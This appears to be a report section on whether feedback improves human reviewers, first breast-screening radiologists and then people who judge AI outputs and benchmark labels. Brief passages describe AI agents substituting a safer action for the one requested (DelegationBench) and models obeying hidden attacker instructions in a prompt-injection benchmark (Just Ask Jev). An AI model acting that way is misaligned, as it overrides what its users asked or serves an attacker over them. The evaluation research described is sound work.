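It is hard to tell whether the radiologists had become more skilled or just more suspicious. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reader ranks cancer cases above normal ones regardless of her threshold for recall, fell by about 5%. Another measure, which also considers whether the reader marked the right place, rose by 11%. The radiologists may have become better at locating tumours and worse at recognising healthy breasts, as we might expect after training that concentrated on one kind of cancer. But the second set was also harder,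 and no control group read it for comparison.

### From practice sets to real screening

Better scores on a practice set matter only if readers also do better at work. Researchers at the University of Sydney have been able to look into this by linking BREAST results to screening records. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 readers in New South Wales for two years before and two years after the year in which they took their first set. These are the median numbers of cancers detected per 10,000 cases:

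| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 readers | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| 28 readers whose rate rose | 52.7 | 62.4 |
| 13 readers whose rate fell | 61.8 | 54.8 |

The overall rise may be due to chance (p = 0.06). The two smaller groups almost changed places, as regression to the mean would produce. A typical reader read about 3,800 cases a year and would have found roughly 44 cancers in two years. With so few cancers, chance alone could easily move her rate by ten per 10,000 between the two periods.

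The changes were not all due to luck, because they were related to how readers had done on the practice set. Readers with high sensitivity and low specificity on that set tended to find more cancers at work in later years, but the area under the ROC curve was unrelated to the change. So the readers whose detection rose seem to have been those most willing to flag a case, rather than those best at telling cancer from normal tissue. The study did not report whether they also recalled more healthy women.

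The same group had already studied readers' audit records. *Clinical performance progress of BREAST participants* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2022), for example, used the records of 39 participants. According to Qenam and colleagues' summary of this earlier work, readers had lower recall rates, higher positive predictive values and higher detection rates after taking part. One of the studies compared participants with readers who had never used a practice set, and among those who read at least 2,000 cases a year, the participants improved relative to the others.

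Fewer recalls together with more cancers found would be a gain in accuracy. But readers weren't randomly assigned to the practice sets, and those who chose to take part may have been more eager to improve in other ways too. They were also receiving other feedback. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* described getting monthly biopsy results and a personal report every three months with their recall rate and the cancers they had found and missed. The practice sets may have added to the effect of these reports, or the reports may have produced much of the improvement.

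Outside Australia, the link between test scores and clinical performance is less clear. After 110 Dutch radiologists completed a similar self-test, its developers planned to make it compulsory but did not expect to set a pass mark soon. AuntMinnieEurope's *Self-tested QA could become routine for Dutch breast imagers* quotes them explaining that they did not know how test scores related to screening performance. Even a strong relationship would not show whether training helps, because good readers may do well both on tests and at work even if practising on a test improves only the test score.

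### Programmes that changed several things at once

The largest reported improvement in real screening comes from Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health care provider. In 1995 its head of radiology, Kim Adcock, began counting the cancers each of his doctors missed. Seven years later, the team was missing one-third fewer cancers, according to California Healthline's *New York Times Examines Practice of ‘Keeping Score’ of Breast Cancer Cases*. Carney and colleagues report that the team also found cancers at an earlier stage and did not recall more women.

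Adcock's doctors received feedback on their results, and some had to get second opinions from a colleague until they improved. But Adcock also dismissed several doctors who had missed too many tumours and moved others who weren't reading enough mammograms to maintain their skills. Removing weaker readers can make a team more accurate even if no individual improves. Suppose eight radiologists each miss 20% of cancers, two others each miss 50%, and all ten read the same number of mammograms. Together they miss 26%. If the two weakest leave and the other eight take over their work with the same accuracy as before, the team misses 20%, almost a quarter fewer cancers.

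The second opinions may also have prevented some misses. The programme is good evidence that a department can use error counts to miss fewer cancers, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from feedback.

Large improvements have also followed teaching courses. In a 1992 study by Linver and colleagues, which both American trials discuss, 12 radiologists from one practice attended a course lasting three or four days. Their cancer detection rate in clinical practice then rose by 40%, while their positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that were cancers, did not change. We would expect that share to fall if they had just flagged more cases indiscriminately. However, the study had no control group, and most of the radiologists had never taken a course in breast imaging before. Radiologists who have since had regular training probably have less to gain.

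Berg and colleagues (2002) gave just over 20 radiologists a one-day course on the BI-RADS scale. Cancer detection on a test rose by about 25%, with no fall in false positives. But the radiologists took the same test immediately before and after the course, so they may have remembered some of the cases. Every case contained an abnormality, so it is hard to judge how the course would affect the way radiologists read mostly normal mammograms. Only a few participants took the test again two or three months later.

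Both courses taught general skills and were not tailored to each radiologist's own errors. Their results suggest that radiologists can improve with instruction, but don't show how much feedback on past mistakes would add.

Britain's screening programme combines many of these methods, including national standards, regular reviews of each reader's results, work in assessment clinics and meetings with other specialists. Carney and colleagues point out that every British reader receives all of them, so nobody can work out what each one contributes.

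Comparing radiologists who happen to receive feedback with those who don't is a weaker substitute for an experiment. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* covers 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms. Those who obtained feedback had higher specificity, with an odds ratio of 1.37. Their sensitivity was about the same, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. Radiologists who spent less than a quarter of their time on breast imaging also had higher specificity. It seems unlikely that reading less made them better, and the link between feedback and specificity may likewise reflect another difference between the radiologists.

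### What studies of peer learning measure

*Peer learning in emergency radiology* evaluated peer learning in one emergency division, where radiologists held regular video conferences that each covered 5 to 15 cases. Along with errors, the cases included "great calls" (17%) and ways to improve how the department worked (15%).

The researchers surveyed the radiologists at the start and after six months, and the survey scores for learning and performance improved. All participants found the system easy to use and preferred it to peer review. The programme also found more errors than peer review had. None of these results measures whether the radiologists later missed fewer abnormalities. People often enjoy a meeting and feel that they have learned from it, and they may be right, but confirming this would require checking their work.

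Finding more errors is valuable to a department, but it doesn't show that radiologists are making fewer. To detect a change in accuracy, researchers would need a separate check that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to submit cases. For instance, outside readers could re-read random samples from before and after the programme began, without knowing which were which. They could do the same at a similar department that had not yet started a programme.

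Itri's study of residents and fellows comes closer to such a test because it counted later discrepancies and included people who had not attended. But it covered trainees and a fixed list of injuries, whereas peer learning is mostly for qualified radiologists and covers whatever cases they submit.

Experts have recommended these methods without waiting for such evidence. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) lists peer review and structured ways of recognising errors among the main strategies against missed cancers. At a 2015 workshop, the radiologist Etta Pisano said that professional societies had adopted many earlier recommendations for better reading, but that nobody had properly assessed whether they worked (Institute of Medicine, *Assessing and Improving the Interpretation of Breast Images*). Robert Smith of the American Cancer Society asked for research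 on how long any improvement lasts. Geller's participants took their second test within about nine months of training, and Itri counted discrepancies for one year, so neither study shows whether improvement lasts more than a year.

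## Why does some feedback teach and other feedback change nothing?

Geller's explained cases and Itri's conferences seem to have taught radiologists something, but Carney's course of statistics did not reduce recalls. The difference may be due to the content of the feedback, the rarity of cancer, the way people search for rare things, or what readers believe and fear about their own results. Experiments support some of these explanations better than others.

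### What a rate leaves out

A reader who learns that she recalls 9% of women while her colleagues recall 5% can conclude that she recalls too many, but not which women she should have passed. The easiest response is to pass more doubtful cases. That raises her threshold (how suspicious an image must look before she recalls the woman) but doesn't make her better at telling cancer from normal tissue. An explained case might improve that skill by showing her a harmless shadow she recalled and the feature that should have reassured her.

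This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on inference. Geller's trial, in which even the control group received a report on their scores, comes closest to a direct test. But the radiologists who used the explained cases also got more practice, so the trial could not separate the effects of explanation and practice.

*Errors in visual search* used laboratory experiments to test whether people who miss a target will miss it again. When targets were clearly visible, the misses were almost random, and the researchers thought that only more time and attention would reduce them. When targets were faint, people were more likely to miss the same ones again, and drawing attention to those targets helped somewhat. Explaining a case to a reader may therefore help with a type of tumour she regularly overlooks, but do little about one she would normally have seen.

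More detailed feedback is not always more useful. Many misses happen because a person never looks at the target. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments that tested whether showing people where they had looked would help. Only one found a benefit, and it disappeared in a nearly identical repeat.

Most breast screening audits were not designed to teach readers. *Audit feedback on reading performance of screening mammograms* (2016) surveyed 17 screening programmes in 14 countries and found that the most common purpose was to monitor quality. The programmes typically reported the number of women screened, the recall rate and the cancer detection rate, usually once a year. An audit can also supply cases to learn from. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* suggests that all readers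 look at the cancers that only one reader caught, since these are often subtle.

### Forty-five cancers a year

English screening readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, according to *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives a detection rate of 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25. A reader who does the minimum therefore meets about 45 detectable cancers a year. If she flags 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is:

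1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.10

Her true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. Her recall rate is much more certain, because every woman she reads counts towards it:

| Measure | Cases that count | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate of 5%, one year | 5,000 women | ±0.6 points |
| Sensitivity of 85%, one year | 45 cancers | ±10 points |
| Sensitivity of 85%, three years | 135 cancers | ±6 points |

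Suppose feedback raises her sensitivity from 85% to 90%. She will then miss four or five cancers a year on average, instead of about seven. But there is roughly a one in five chance that, through bad luck, she will miss more cancers in the year after the feedback than in the year before. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, an auditor would need about 680 cancers from before the feedback and 680 from after it, which at 45 a year means 15 years of her work in each period.

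The problem is worse in the United States, where the minimum is 480 mammograms a year, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021). At the English detection rate, those mammograms would include about four cancers, so a single miss would lower a radiologist's measured sensitivity by more than 20 percentage points.

These sums assume that the auditor knows about every cancer straight away, but an interval cancer may not appear for up to three years. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that the number of cancers each reader misses and a colleague catches is small, so it will vary from year to year. Even when a whole screening service detects too few cancers, the NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* tells it to examine three years of data together.

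So a reader who changes how she looks at mammograms can't tell from her next audit whether the change helped. She also has few mistakes to learn from, about seven a year in this example. Geller's disc contained 18 cancers, as many as she would see in nearly five months of screening. I infer that this concentration helped the radiologists who used it. But the rarity of cancer can't explain why Carney's course failed, because recalls are common enough for a change in them to show.

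### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity may also affect how carefully people look. In an early experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of displays. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

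*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift in threshold was about as large in professionals as in novices. It was larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have exaggerated it.

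The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly have it confirmed that there was nothing to find, so they probably learn to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of displays had no reliable effect, but all of that evidence came from one publication. Screening readers rarely learn the true answer right away, so experiments with immediate feedback may overstate the problem in clinics.

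Rarity can have the opposite effect when people classify items one at a time, instead of searching for something, and get no feedback. As one category becomes rarer, they start to include milder examples in it. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which withholding feedback caused this drift and providing it made people stricter. Someone who decides whether each chatbot reply is harmful has a similar task. As harmful replies become rarer, that person might gradually start to flag milder ones.

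In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the low-prevalence effect in real breast screening. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers.

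| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that were missed in ordinary work, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

The experiment cannot prove that rarity caused the misses, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, but interruptions and time pressure may have been higher there too. If only the radiologists' threshold for flagging had changed, the standard statistical model predicts that they would have flagged about 42% of the healthy women in the laboratory.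 They flagged 27%, so they may also have searched better there, although with only 50 healthy women the difference could be due to chance.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation for some laboratory results. They found that people who miss rare targets have often noticed them but pressed "absent" too quickly, and can correct the mistake if allowed to. This seems less likely to explain the misses in the hospital, where radiologists had to complete a report on each case.

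### Bursts of frequent targets

If people miss targets because they expect none, showing them more targets might help. Wolfe's team tested this by putting a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, between long periods of rare targets without feedback. People became readier to report a target, and remained so when targets became rare again. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar study of airport security staff, who searched three sets of bags with few banned objects, then one with many, then another with few. They became better at finding the objects in the set with many, and stayed better in the last set.

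In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of ordinary displays. Students found more of these Ts when 50 displays with feedback were added, whether in one block or scattered throughout.

In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. One letter appeared in 80% of the seeded displays, and students' detection of that letter in ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that students had begun to look towards shapes resembling the more common letter. If readers respond the same way, practice on one type of tumour may do little to help them detect other types.

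The seeded displays seemed to help even the half of the students in the later experiment who got no feedback on them. The benefit apparently came mainly from expecting more targets. This complicates the argument for explained cases, because some of the gain from a set rich in cancers might come from the cancers rather than the explanations.

False alarms stayed below about 2% in the students' experiments, but Ls and Ts are easy to tell apart. Mammograms are much more ambiguous, so readiness to report a target could cause more false alarms there. Caruso and colleagues describe a laboratory mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too many images. Showing a department's readers only missed cancers might have a similar effect. Trieu's radiologists in Vietnam may be an example, since they flagged more healthy women after practising on one kind of cancer.

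There is no good evidence that the gains last. The experiments measured them within a single session, and Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says only that the burst worked "at least for a while". At the time, researchers had not yet tried the burst on radiologists.

Airports already use seeded cases continually. Software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a bag and tells the screener at once if she has spotted it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose in airports that used the system compared with those that did not. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified. In breast screening, a second reader may do as much good, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

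### Do radiologists know how well they are doing?

Feedback can correct a false belief only if the reader takes it in. *Reality check* (2006) compared what 105 American radiologists believed about their work with the records of 336,128 screening examinations they had read. All the radiologists routinely read mammograms and received regular feedback.

| | Radiologists' average estimate | Actual average |
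|---|---|---|
| Women sent for more images immediately | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Women asked to return early for a follow-up | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Women sent straight for biopsy or to a surgeon | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Recommended biopsies that found cancer | 18.3% | 27.6% |

On average, the radiologists judged themselves too harshly, thinking they sent five times as many women for an immediate biopsy or surgical opinion as they did.

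A later survey of 174 radiologists, led by Andrea Cook, suggests a different problem, which is that some radiologists overestimate their skill. Yee (2012), in *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?*, reports that 78% of those surveyed accurately estimated their recall rate and 74% their cancer detection rate, but only 19% accurately estimated their false-positive rate. One-third thought they had fewer false positives than their peers. Cook's co-author Diana Miglioretti argued that radiologists who believe they are better than they are will have little motivation to get more training.

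Some of these radiologists may have misunderstood the term "false-positive rate". If a radiologist recalls 100 women in 1,000 and five of them have cancer, her recall rate is 10% and her false-positive rate is about 9.5%. She would be unlikely to know the first figure and not the second unless she thought "false-positive rate" meant something else, such as the share of recalled women who turn out to be healthy. Audits may work better if auditors explain their measures.

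Cook's team found little evidence that audit reports improved self-knowledge. But 96% of the radiologists received the reports, and the roughly seven who did not are too few for a useful comparison. Both surveys show that people can receive audits and still have a poor idea of their results. Neither survey tested whether correcting that idea improves their work, and the failure of Carney's course suggests that self-knowledge is not enough to improve it.

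### Does fear of blame hide errors?

Readers may also resist feedback that threatens their reputation. *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?* (Koo and Smith, 2019) reports that before late 2011, fewer than a dozen radiologists attended the error meetings at a large hospital trust in Leeds. Those discussing the cases tended to assign blame, those who had made the errors felt guilty, and the same mistakes seemed to recur.

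The department then made the cases anonymous and focused on education. It also cancelled other work so that people could attend, linked attendance to appraisal and served a good lunch. About 30 consultants came to each meeting. The share who submitted at least one case a year rose from 45% in 2012 to 72% in 2016. Colleagues also began to submit "good spots", difficult findings that a radiologist had reported correctly. That radiologist was named and received a small gift, such as a bottle of Yorkshire beer.

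Attendance rose, but the share of consultants who submitted one of their own errors barely changed, from 22% to 28%. Consultants may still have been embarrassed despite the anonymity, or they may not have known about most of their errors until a colleague found them. Because the department made several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the rise in attendance came from removing blame and how much from the free time or the lunch.

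The idea that scoring makes people hide errors therefore rests on surveys and experience, including the American practices that reported fear of getting colleagues punished. The inference is reasonable, but none of this evidence comes from an experiment that assigned departments to scored or unscored review.

### The dispute over scoring

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 draft standards forbid scores in learning meetings and forbid anyone from using the meetings to track an individual's error rate. The person who runs the meetings may not also be in charge of clinical governance, the hospital's system for overseeing safety and performance. The College argues that radiologists would otherwise fear that the cases they submit could be used against them. It adds that shame and loss of confidence after an error can last for years, and that distress makes further errors more likely.

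Scores are also unreliable, which is another reason to leave them out. If 21 specialists can barely agree on a RADPEER score, a radiologist has good reason to resent a bad score and learns little from it. The cases are also a poor basis for judging anyone, because colleagues choose which ones to submit. In Leeds, the chair's special interest in melanoma led to too many melanoma cases.

Hospitals and regulators have a strong case too. A supportive meeting doesn't help a patient whose scan goes to an unsafe reader, and someone has to notice that the reader is unsafe. The College estimates that up to 90% of NHS radiology departments send some scans to outside companies, and it says hospitals increasingly expect those companies to provide error rates for individual readers. Kaiser Permanente Colorado's radiologists missed fewer cancers after it began counting each radiologist's misses and acting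 on the results, although some of the improvement came from removing weak readers.

Readers do not necessarily object to being measured. In *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences*, 76% of 251 breast radiologists thought a mandatory performance test would be helpful, although only 28% had to take tests regularly. Radiologists who answer a survey about quality may care more about it than those who don't. But a test with known answers is a fairer way to judge a reader than a colleague's opinion of a disputed scan.

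The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The College accepts that hospitals must monitor individual error rates, but wants them to do it elsewhere. In its own audit of breast screening readers, it recommends giving each reader their results and considering retraining if a pattern is worrying.

English breast screening also combines learning with accountability more closely than the draft would allow in a learning meeting. *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* says that reviews of interval cancers should both identify learning points and alert services to practice outside the guidance. Readers discuss their participation in these reviews at their annual appraisal. Combining the two in this way may be less harmful than scoring submitted cases, because later diagnoses reveal interval cancers whether or not a reader wants to report them. Fear can do more damage in ordinary hospital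 radiology, where many errors surface only if a colleague speaks up.

However, this separation can hide repeated errors by one person. Suppose three colleagues each submit a different missed fracture to a learning meeting, and the same radiologist missed all three. Each case may look like an ordinary slip, and because the cases are anonymous, the group can't see that they involve the same radiologist. The College says that submitting a case does not excuse anyone from reporting a safety concern through the formal system, but each colleague knows about only one miss. The hospital will find the pattern only if it also monitors individual readers.

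A department that keeps measurement out of its meetings also cannot show from the meetings alone that they work. Under the draft, departments would periodically review their cases, themes and feedback and share a summary that demonstrates the value of the meetings. Leeds kept records like these for five years, and they show that more consultants contributed cases, but not whether the radiologists missed fewer cancers. Finding that out would take performance data from outside the meetings. Totals for the whole department would be enough, so the hospital would not have to name anyone.

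## How accurate are people who judge AI outputs, and does feedback help them?

People who check AI outputs miss many faults, even when they know the subject and have been warned that the AI can be wrong. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with seeded cases. Few researchers have tested whether feedback makes reviewers better at finding faults.

### Experts who checked an AI judge

For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to review the verdicts of an AI judge. The judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities by themselves. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

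The researchers had altered some of the judge's scores by at least two points. The experts knew the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The analysis covered 26 altered scores that a viewer could show to be wrong from the video alone.

The experts rejected 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the four-point errors, in which the worst possible mark replaced the best or the reverse, but only 29% of the two-point errors. They caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

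The 44% may make the experts look less perceptive than they were, because a middling agreement rating of 3 out of 5 counted as missing the error. Average agreement was 2.73 for altered scores and 3.85 for correct ones, so some experts probably doubted the altered scores without rejecting them.

If only 50 of 1,000 outputs were faulty, reviewers with these rates would catch 22 of the faults but also reject 95 sound outputs, so only 19% of their rejections would be right. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were altered, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people might catch an even smaller share of faults when faults are rarer than that.

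After seeing the judge's score, experts revised their own in only 21% of cases where the judge's score had been altered and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. An expert who had already scored the video correctly had no reason to change her score when the judge got it wrong, so this may not be a failing. But an organisation that keeps only final ratings would have no record of its reviewers' doubts about the AI.

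The reference standard in this study is fairly weak. One researcher decided the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts had agreed only moderately when they worked alone. However, the experts distinguished altered scores from correct ones about as well when the researchers used the experts' average as the standard.

A panel's average can also be wrong, as one real error shows. The narrator of a biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. Arbitration would not have caught it because the experts all agreed.

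### People who corrected an AI's figures

In a much larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) showed 2,784 online workers in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, imitating errors a language model had made on such tables. Experts had already established the true figures.

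Each worker saw ten tables, of which the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong suggestion. The workers judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, only somewhat better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion.

Their success depended mostly on what they had to notice:

| Suggested figure | Share of people who judged it correctly |
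|---|---|
| Contains wrong digits | 82% |
| Appears in the table, but for another year or type of emission | 77% |
| Breaks a rule about which figures count | 31% |
| Is correct, but looks wrong to someone without specialist knowledge | 21% |

The workers did well when they could compare the suggestion with the table but badly when they had to understand the rules, even though every screen showed a summary of them. The last row comes from a single table, for the phone company BlackBerry. With so few tables, the overall accuracy depends heavily on which ones the researchers included. The workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so a supervisor could not have used their speed to find cases to recheck.

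Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the job. For one of these, half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they accepted more wrong ones (more undercorrection) but rejected fewer correct ones (less overcorrection). Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them better or worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

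In a second comparison, the AI's first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the next seven. Apparently nobody told the workers whether their verdicts were right, so some may not have realised when the first three suggestions were wrong.

A bonus did not improve accuracy either. Half of the workers could win £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth. Earlier crowd-work experiments had mixed results. One from 2015 suggested that performance pay increased engagement, while others from 2011 and 2013 found no effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. It also could not help reviewers understand the rules, and misunderstood rules caused most of the errors.

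Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the three features. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered questions about AI and automation. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions, while the sceptics rejected more correct ones but were more accurate overall. The link remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

Hiring sceptics on this evidence would be rash. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so sceptical workers may have differed in other ways. More importantly, most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to object. If only one in twenty suggestions were wrong, the sceptics' extra false alarms might outweigh the extra errors they caught.

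Longer outputs are also harder to judge. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features like fluent writing and plausible citations, and let well-written errors pass. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so they could not separate the effect of harder material from that of tiredness.

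### What audits of answer keys reveal

Researchers have also re-examined old verdicts that people gave or approved. An AI benchmark is a set of test items with an answer key, which developers use to compare models. If people wrote or checked the key, auditing it resembles discrepancy review in a hospital. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that errors in a key can spread, because developers rarely revisit the key after release and often copy it into new benchmarks.

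In the largest of these audits, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine individual tasks from 168 benchmarks. They report critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. That figure includes ambiguous instructions and software conflicts as well as wrong answers, so it isn't an error rate for human verdicts. Experts checked the agent's objections, which helps to establish its positive predictive value but not its sensitivity.

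*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of picture labels, found that about 36% of the images in a benchmark called ImageNet-Hard have no correct answer in the key, which is an even higher rate. But ImageNet-Hard collects images that AI models get wrong, and a model that recognises the object is still marked wrong if the label is wrong. The benchmark therefore collects labelling errors along with hard images, much as a hospital's learning meetings attract unusual mistakes. The rate for ordinary images could be far lower.

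The same audit compared two AI judges with a person who labelled images without seeing the existing answers. In most of ImageNet-Hard's sources, the judges together missed about a third of the wrong labels that the person found. In another benchmark, ImageNet-A, they missed almost all of the wrong labels the person found. An automated audit can evidently look reassuring because the AI judge makes the same mistakes that are already in the answer key.

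*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a way to find suspicious labels without rereading them all. Stronger models should normally answer a question correctly more often than weaker ones, so if they are marked wrong more often, the answer key is probably wrong. The researchers applied this test to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were errors. This result doesn't show the method's sensitivity, which is the share of all wrong labels that it finds. The method also can't detect an error that the strongest models share with the people who wrote the key.

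Reviewers changed far fewer verdicts in an audit of *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. Software had generated the records and labels. Two people then independently reviewed every record, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers reversed five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts (0.5%) but made 165 changes to the more detailed labels on unsafe records, such as the source of the risk or how the agent failed.

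The low figure may mean that the original verdicts were good, or that the reviewers missed errors because they could see each record's label. Radiologists find far fewer errors when they can see the first report. The five reviewers also belonged to the team that built the benchmark.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and differences of judgement

Two reviewers sometimes disagree because they read the instructions differently, not because one was careless. For *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers assessed the same 200 actions. One marked 197 as correct and three as uncertain, while the other marked 192 as correct and eight as incorrect.

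The two reviewers agreed on whether the action was correct in 95.5% of cases. But two people who each approve nearly everything would agree on about 94.6% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.17. The disagreement came from the rule, which the reviewers interpreted differently when an agent replaced the requested action with a safer one. More careful reading would not have resolved this. They agreed on whether the action was safe in 98.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.79.

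A rule can also be clear and still produce wrong verdicts. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports an audit of 24 benchmarks for alignment failures, which are behaviours that go against what an AI's developers or users intended. Eight had a defect that changed the verdict on some items. One of the eight checks whether an AI obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a text. It counts the attack as successful only if the AI also answers the attacker's question correctly. Of 89 responses that this rule recorded as failed attacks, 83 had followed the hidden instruction but given a wrong answer. A reviewer who applied the rule perfectly would have passed all 83. Feedback would not help that reviewer, because the error is in the rule.

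The hardest cases are those in which informed people want different things or expect different results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. They used a language model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

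To check the scores, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Across all levels of confidence, they agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, when chance would give 50%. The team highlights a rise from 53% to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Most of that rise seems to come from selecting confident verdicts rather than from the discussion. Among strongly confident verdicts alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be chance because there were only 65 to 76 comparisons at each stage.

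The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Based on 85 of the pairs, the team estimates that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team simulated a second opinion by drawing one score for each from the researchers in the other pair. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

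The 77% measures how often people agree on fairly clear cases, so it doesn't show how accurate they are. If every pair had a true answer and two equally good researchers made unrelated errors, each would have to be right about 87% of the time to agree that often. But there may be no single true answer for research proposals, and the reference standard is one colleague's opinion.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement:

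| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| They weighed importance, practicality and originality differently | 21% |
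| Other reasons | 19% |

Only the disagreements in the first two rows, 26% of the total, clearly come from a reviewer's mistake or gap in knowledge. Another 11% come from unclear text or an unclear task. The largest share, 44%, reflects different expectations or priorities. Carrying out the research could show whose expectations were right, but people could still have different priorities. An organisation that counted all these disagreements as errors would correct some reviewers who had made no mistake.

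Reviewers might misread less often if they had more time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

AI research proposals can also be judged by what researchers later choose to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written proposals with papers published afterwards, but warns that a proposal nobody pursued may still have been valuable. The study therefore also had experts compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the unmatched AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the unmatched human papers. This suggests that the difference was not just a matter of preference, although the experts were still only predicting success.

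### An audit loop for people and an AI judge

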